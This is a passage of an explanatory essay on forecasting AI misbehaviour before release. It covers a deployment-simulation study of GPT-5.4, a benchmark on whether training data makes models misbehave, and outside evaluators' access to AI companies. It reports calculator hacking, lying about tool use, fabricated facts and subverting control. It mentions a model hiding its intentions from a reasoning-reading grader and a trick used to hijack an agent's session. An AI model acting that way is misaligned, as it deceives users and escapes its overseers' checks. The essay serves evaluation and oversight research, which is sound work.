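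Over three releases and 20 categories, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

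### A proper score that favours common faults

Suppose the grader flags K of N real replies, and the forecast rate was p. The registered penalty is

−(1/N) [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, averaged over all the replies. It gives an infinite penalty when a forecast of zero is wrong, so Williams and colleagues calculate every forecast rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is always above zero.

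For a rare behaviour with an observed rate q, the penalty for forecasting p exceeds the penalty for forecasting b by roughly

q ln(b/p) − (b − p).

For calculator hacking, the simulation's p was 1.7 per 100,000 and GPT-5.2's b was 11.0 per 100,000, so the simulation lost 0.00035 × 1.87 − 0.00009 = 0.00056. It lost another 0.0010 on fabricated facts, but gained almost as much on lying about tools and 0.000014 on extremism.

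Because the gap grows with q, the most common behaviours largely determine the average. Fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as extremism, although most people would consider extremism more serious. The two big losses, on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, outweighed the simulation's net gain on the other 18 categories. A verdict that depends on two or three behaviours could easily change with the next model.

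For most of the paper, Williams and colleagues therefore use a plainer measure, the larger rate divided by the smaller. The extremism forecast was off by a factor of 3.5 and the fabricated-facts forecast by a factor of 2.5. These factors are more useful than the p-values to a reader who worries about rare and serious faults.

### Why the worst forecast failed

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users' requests have changed or because the simulation doesn't work like the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the requests the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment.

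Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the imitation of the service and the real one. With a perfect imitation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say that they have since fixed it. The diagnosis is convincing, but the repaired method, like a retrained weather model, must be tested on a new forecast before anyone can say how good it is.

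Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what an agent does next depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm being forecast. In a trial on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

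This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these four aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

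But the simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned its instructions against this judge over eight rounds. A different or stronger model might still be able to tell real sessions from replayed ones. The researchers also found similar rates of misbehaviour in real and replayed sessions with the same model, which is more direct evidence that the method can work for agents.

### How blind the forecast was

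Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but their measurement window, 12 to 26 March, implies a release on 5 March. Different time zones might explain the discrepancy, and nobody could have had useful results within a day.

After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "same as last time" forecast look much worse than it was.

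| Version of the forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first version is a blind prediction in the strict sense, and it supports neither hypothesis. The second used held-out data whose outcomes were already in OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the Challenging Prompts doesn't count as confirmation. They published every version even though both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is a good reason to believe the rest of their account.

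OpenAI followed some of the other steps of a blind check. It made an exact claim and fixed the score and baselines in advance. But it also built the model and the grader, made the forecasts, held the outcomes, and wrote the verdict. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in the published tables, but they can't regrade the conversations because those are private.

The ground truth is also weaker than it looks, because it consists of labels from GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model. Suppose this grader detects only half of a model's lies about tools. If the true rate is 200 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, the forecast and the later check will both give 100, and the forecast will get a perfect score despite being half the true rate. Weather services have the same problem when they score a model against analyses that share its errors.

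For the dishonest behaviours, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning. A model that learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning would appear to improve in both the forecast and the check. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but an outside team that read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies would provide better evidence.

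The rates also change while a model is in service. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's period of service than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. A forecast therefore has to specify its dates in advance, because a developer who could choose them afterwards could pick a period with favourable results.

### What 700,000 conversations can miss

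The third hypothesis concerned misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind, but this leaves open how common a new kind could have been without the audit detecting it.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. They then looked for the lowest rate at which a behaviour would have at most a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, that rate is 0.00286 percent, or 20 appearances on average. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once, so the total chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent.

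The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it requires an audit that can detect a new behaviour from a single example. Even ten examples may not be enough in practice. The main evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which in hindsight it would have discovered before GPT-5.1's release.

In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a behaviour with a rate just below the threshold could occur almost 2,900 times a day. A rarer event, such as a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations, has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

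Williams and colleagues suggest that developers replay more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and correct for the oversampling afterwards. They note that this can't reveal dangers that come with new abilities, because nobody has yet had the conversations that would bring them out. For example, replaying an old chat about recipes gives a model no opportunity to break into another company's computers.

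### Forecasts by outsiders

Outsiders could use the same method with conversations that are already public. Williams and colleagues tried this by replaying 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset to each of three GPT-5 models. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish their chats.

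These forecasts were still useful, though they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

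Williams and colleagues argue that outsiders could therefore audit several companies' models on the same conversations, which private data don't allow. They add that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others', since the chats came from ChatGPT. An outside team could also publish its forecasts before a company published its own, which could discourage the company from skewing its numbers. But only OpenAI can count how often ChatGPT misbehaves in real use, so outsiders still depend on the developer to check their forecasts.

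Outsiders can find the answers themselves if they forecast something they can test. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether a given set of training data will make a given model misbehave. This matters because training on data with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and developers usually find out only by testing the trained model.

The AlignmentForecastBench benchmark has over 5,000 questions, built from 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. A question might be whether a model will become more deceptive after training on 1,000 examples of flattering business advice. To settle each one, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after training it. The answer is yes if the model chose the bad option significantly more often after training, and the increase was larger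 than harmless training would explain.

The test questions used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasters hadn't learned from. The failure emerged in about 22 percent of these cases. Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Ranks a pair correctly | Brier score |
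|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 48–65% | – |
| An open model trained on the task | 68% | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals below | 79% | 0.206 |
| A simple formula combining the four signals | 80% | 0.134 |

The formula is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Its inputs are how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs, how strongly the data push the model towards it, how strongly they push the model towards any failure, and how often the model already chose the bad option. An AI model reads the data and estimates both the push towards this failure and the push towards any failure. The formula depends almost entirely on the push towards any failure, so it mainly predicts whether the data will do harm and, to a much lesser extent, which harm.

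A forecaster who knew the overall frequency and said "22 percent" every time would have a Brier score of about 0.17. The formula therefore has a skill score of about 0.22 against that baseline, a modest improvement. Given the same information, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that it scored worse than the constant forecast.

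These questions have a practical advantage over real traffic because several of the test models are open, so anyone with enough computing power can train one and check the result. A contest organiser could collect forecasts first and do the training afterwards. Chen and colleagues have published their code and data, so others can repeat the work, but future forecasters may have seen the answers. A contest would therefore need new training data each time, as CASP needs new proteins.

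The quiz answers are also limited evidence, because choosing a bad option in a quiz isn't the same as behaving badly. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from training data. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the quiz, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmark also covers only brief additional training on 1,000 examples, which is a small part of how companies make their models. OpenAI helped fund the work, and Tomek Korbak is an author of both this study and the deployment simulation.

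### Who could keep the forecasts and the outcomes

Any developer can easily seal a forecast by registering it in a public registry that records the date, as Williams and colleagues did. But no registry can make a developer register a forecast for every model, so a company could skip the releases it expected to go badly. The outcomes are much harder to check independently, because they are recorded in the logs of the company whose forecast they would test.

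In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the same access as employees. The arrangements they have since announced differ considerably.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR, six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or privileged legal exchanges, and generally no model architecture |
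| OpenAI: Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Interviews usable only if OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI: Transluce, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
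| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's terms come closer to the promise. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. METR could therefore independently judge a forecast about Anthropic's agents, such as the probability that one will enter an outside computer without permission.

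METR couldn't check a forecast about Claude's conversations with customers, because it isn't allowed to see customer data. To protect privacy, Anthropic could run a frozen grader in METR's presence and hand over only the totals. METR would still have to trust that the sample was complete and the grader accurate.

Anthropic's other evaluators may be less independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not own shares in the company or receive funding from it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. CASP would probably not let a contestant's business partner judge that contestant's category.

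OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, sets out its four questions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One is whether models have tried to subvert control during OpenAI's internal use. A "no" is more testable than a rating of "very low" because logs could prove it wrong. But the question concerns what models have already done, so it would need a future period and a probability to become a forecast.

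In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for cuts. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which leaves a gap in the public record, since a model can do harm inside a company before anyone decides to release it.

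Critics consider the programme a retreat from what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that few can speak freely to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that each evaluator has different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms do differ. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

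An evaluator scoring a forecast needs logs more than hearsay, but somebody has to establish that the logs are complete. If an incident went unrecorded, an employee who knows about it may be the only person who can point out the omission.

Outside reviewers have so far mostly judged arguments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI systems that do AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey on the use of Anthropic's model was too small and coarse to reveal much about the risk. Criticism like this can improve a report, but no later event will show whether METR or Anthropic was right. They could check a dated forecast against what happened.

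Government institutes would be good custodians of forecasts because they don't sell AI models. They can also test models themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American institute, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a trick that misled the AI, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time. This was a capability test with a clear answer. But OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart are voluntary, so under them neither institute can demand the logs it would need to score a forecast about behaviour.

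A register of incidents could supply the outcomes needed to check forecasts of behaviour that does visible damage. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that number, and a company might count the same events differently. A register would therefore need a fixed definition of an incident and someone other than the developer to apply it.

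A register would also have to record how much each model was used. Ten incidents in a million agent sessions is a far lower rate than ten in a thousand, and a forecaster who correctly expected no incidents would get no credit if the register listed only incidents. Even a good register would contain only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so it would have missed the breaches by Anthropic's models until late July.

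A legal duty to submit to audits, the approach associated with Illinois, could prevent developers from choosing their own auditor or refusing to be audited. But a company may follow its written safety procedures perfectly while its models behave worse than it expected, so an auditor who checks only whether the company followed them can't judge the models' behaviour. For auditors to judge behaviour, the law would have to require dated forecasts and let auditors compare them with the logs.

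The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no such duty. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, but they differ from METR's work at Anthropic in scope, access and publication rules. Companies can thus honour the same pledge with results that nobody can compare. Weather centres' results had the same problem before the WMO told them all how to score their forecasts.
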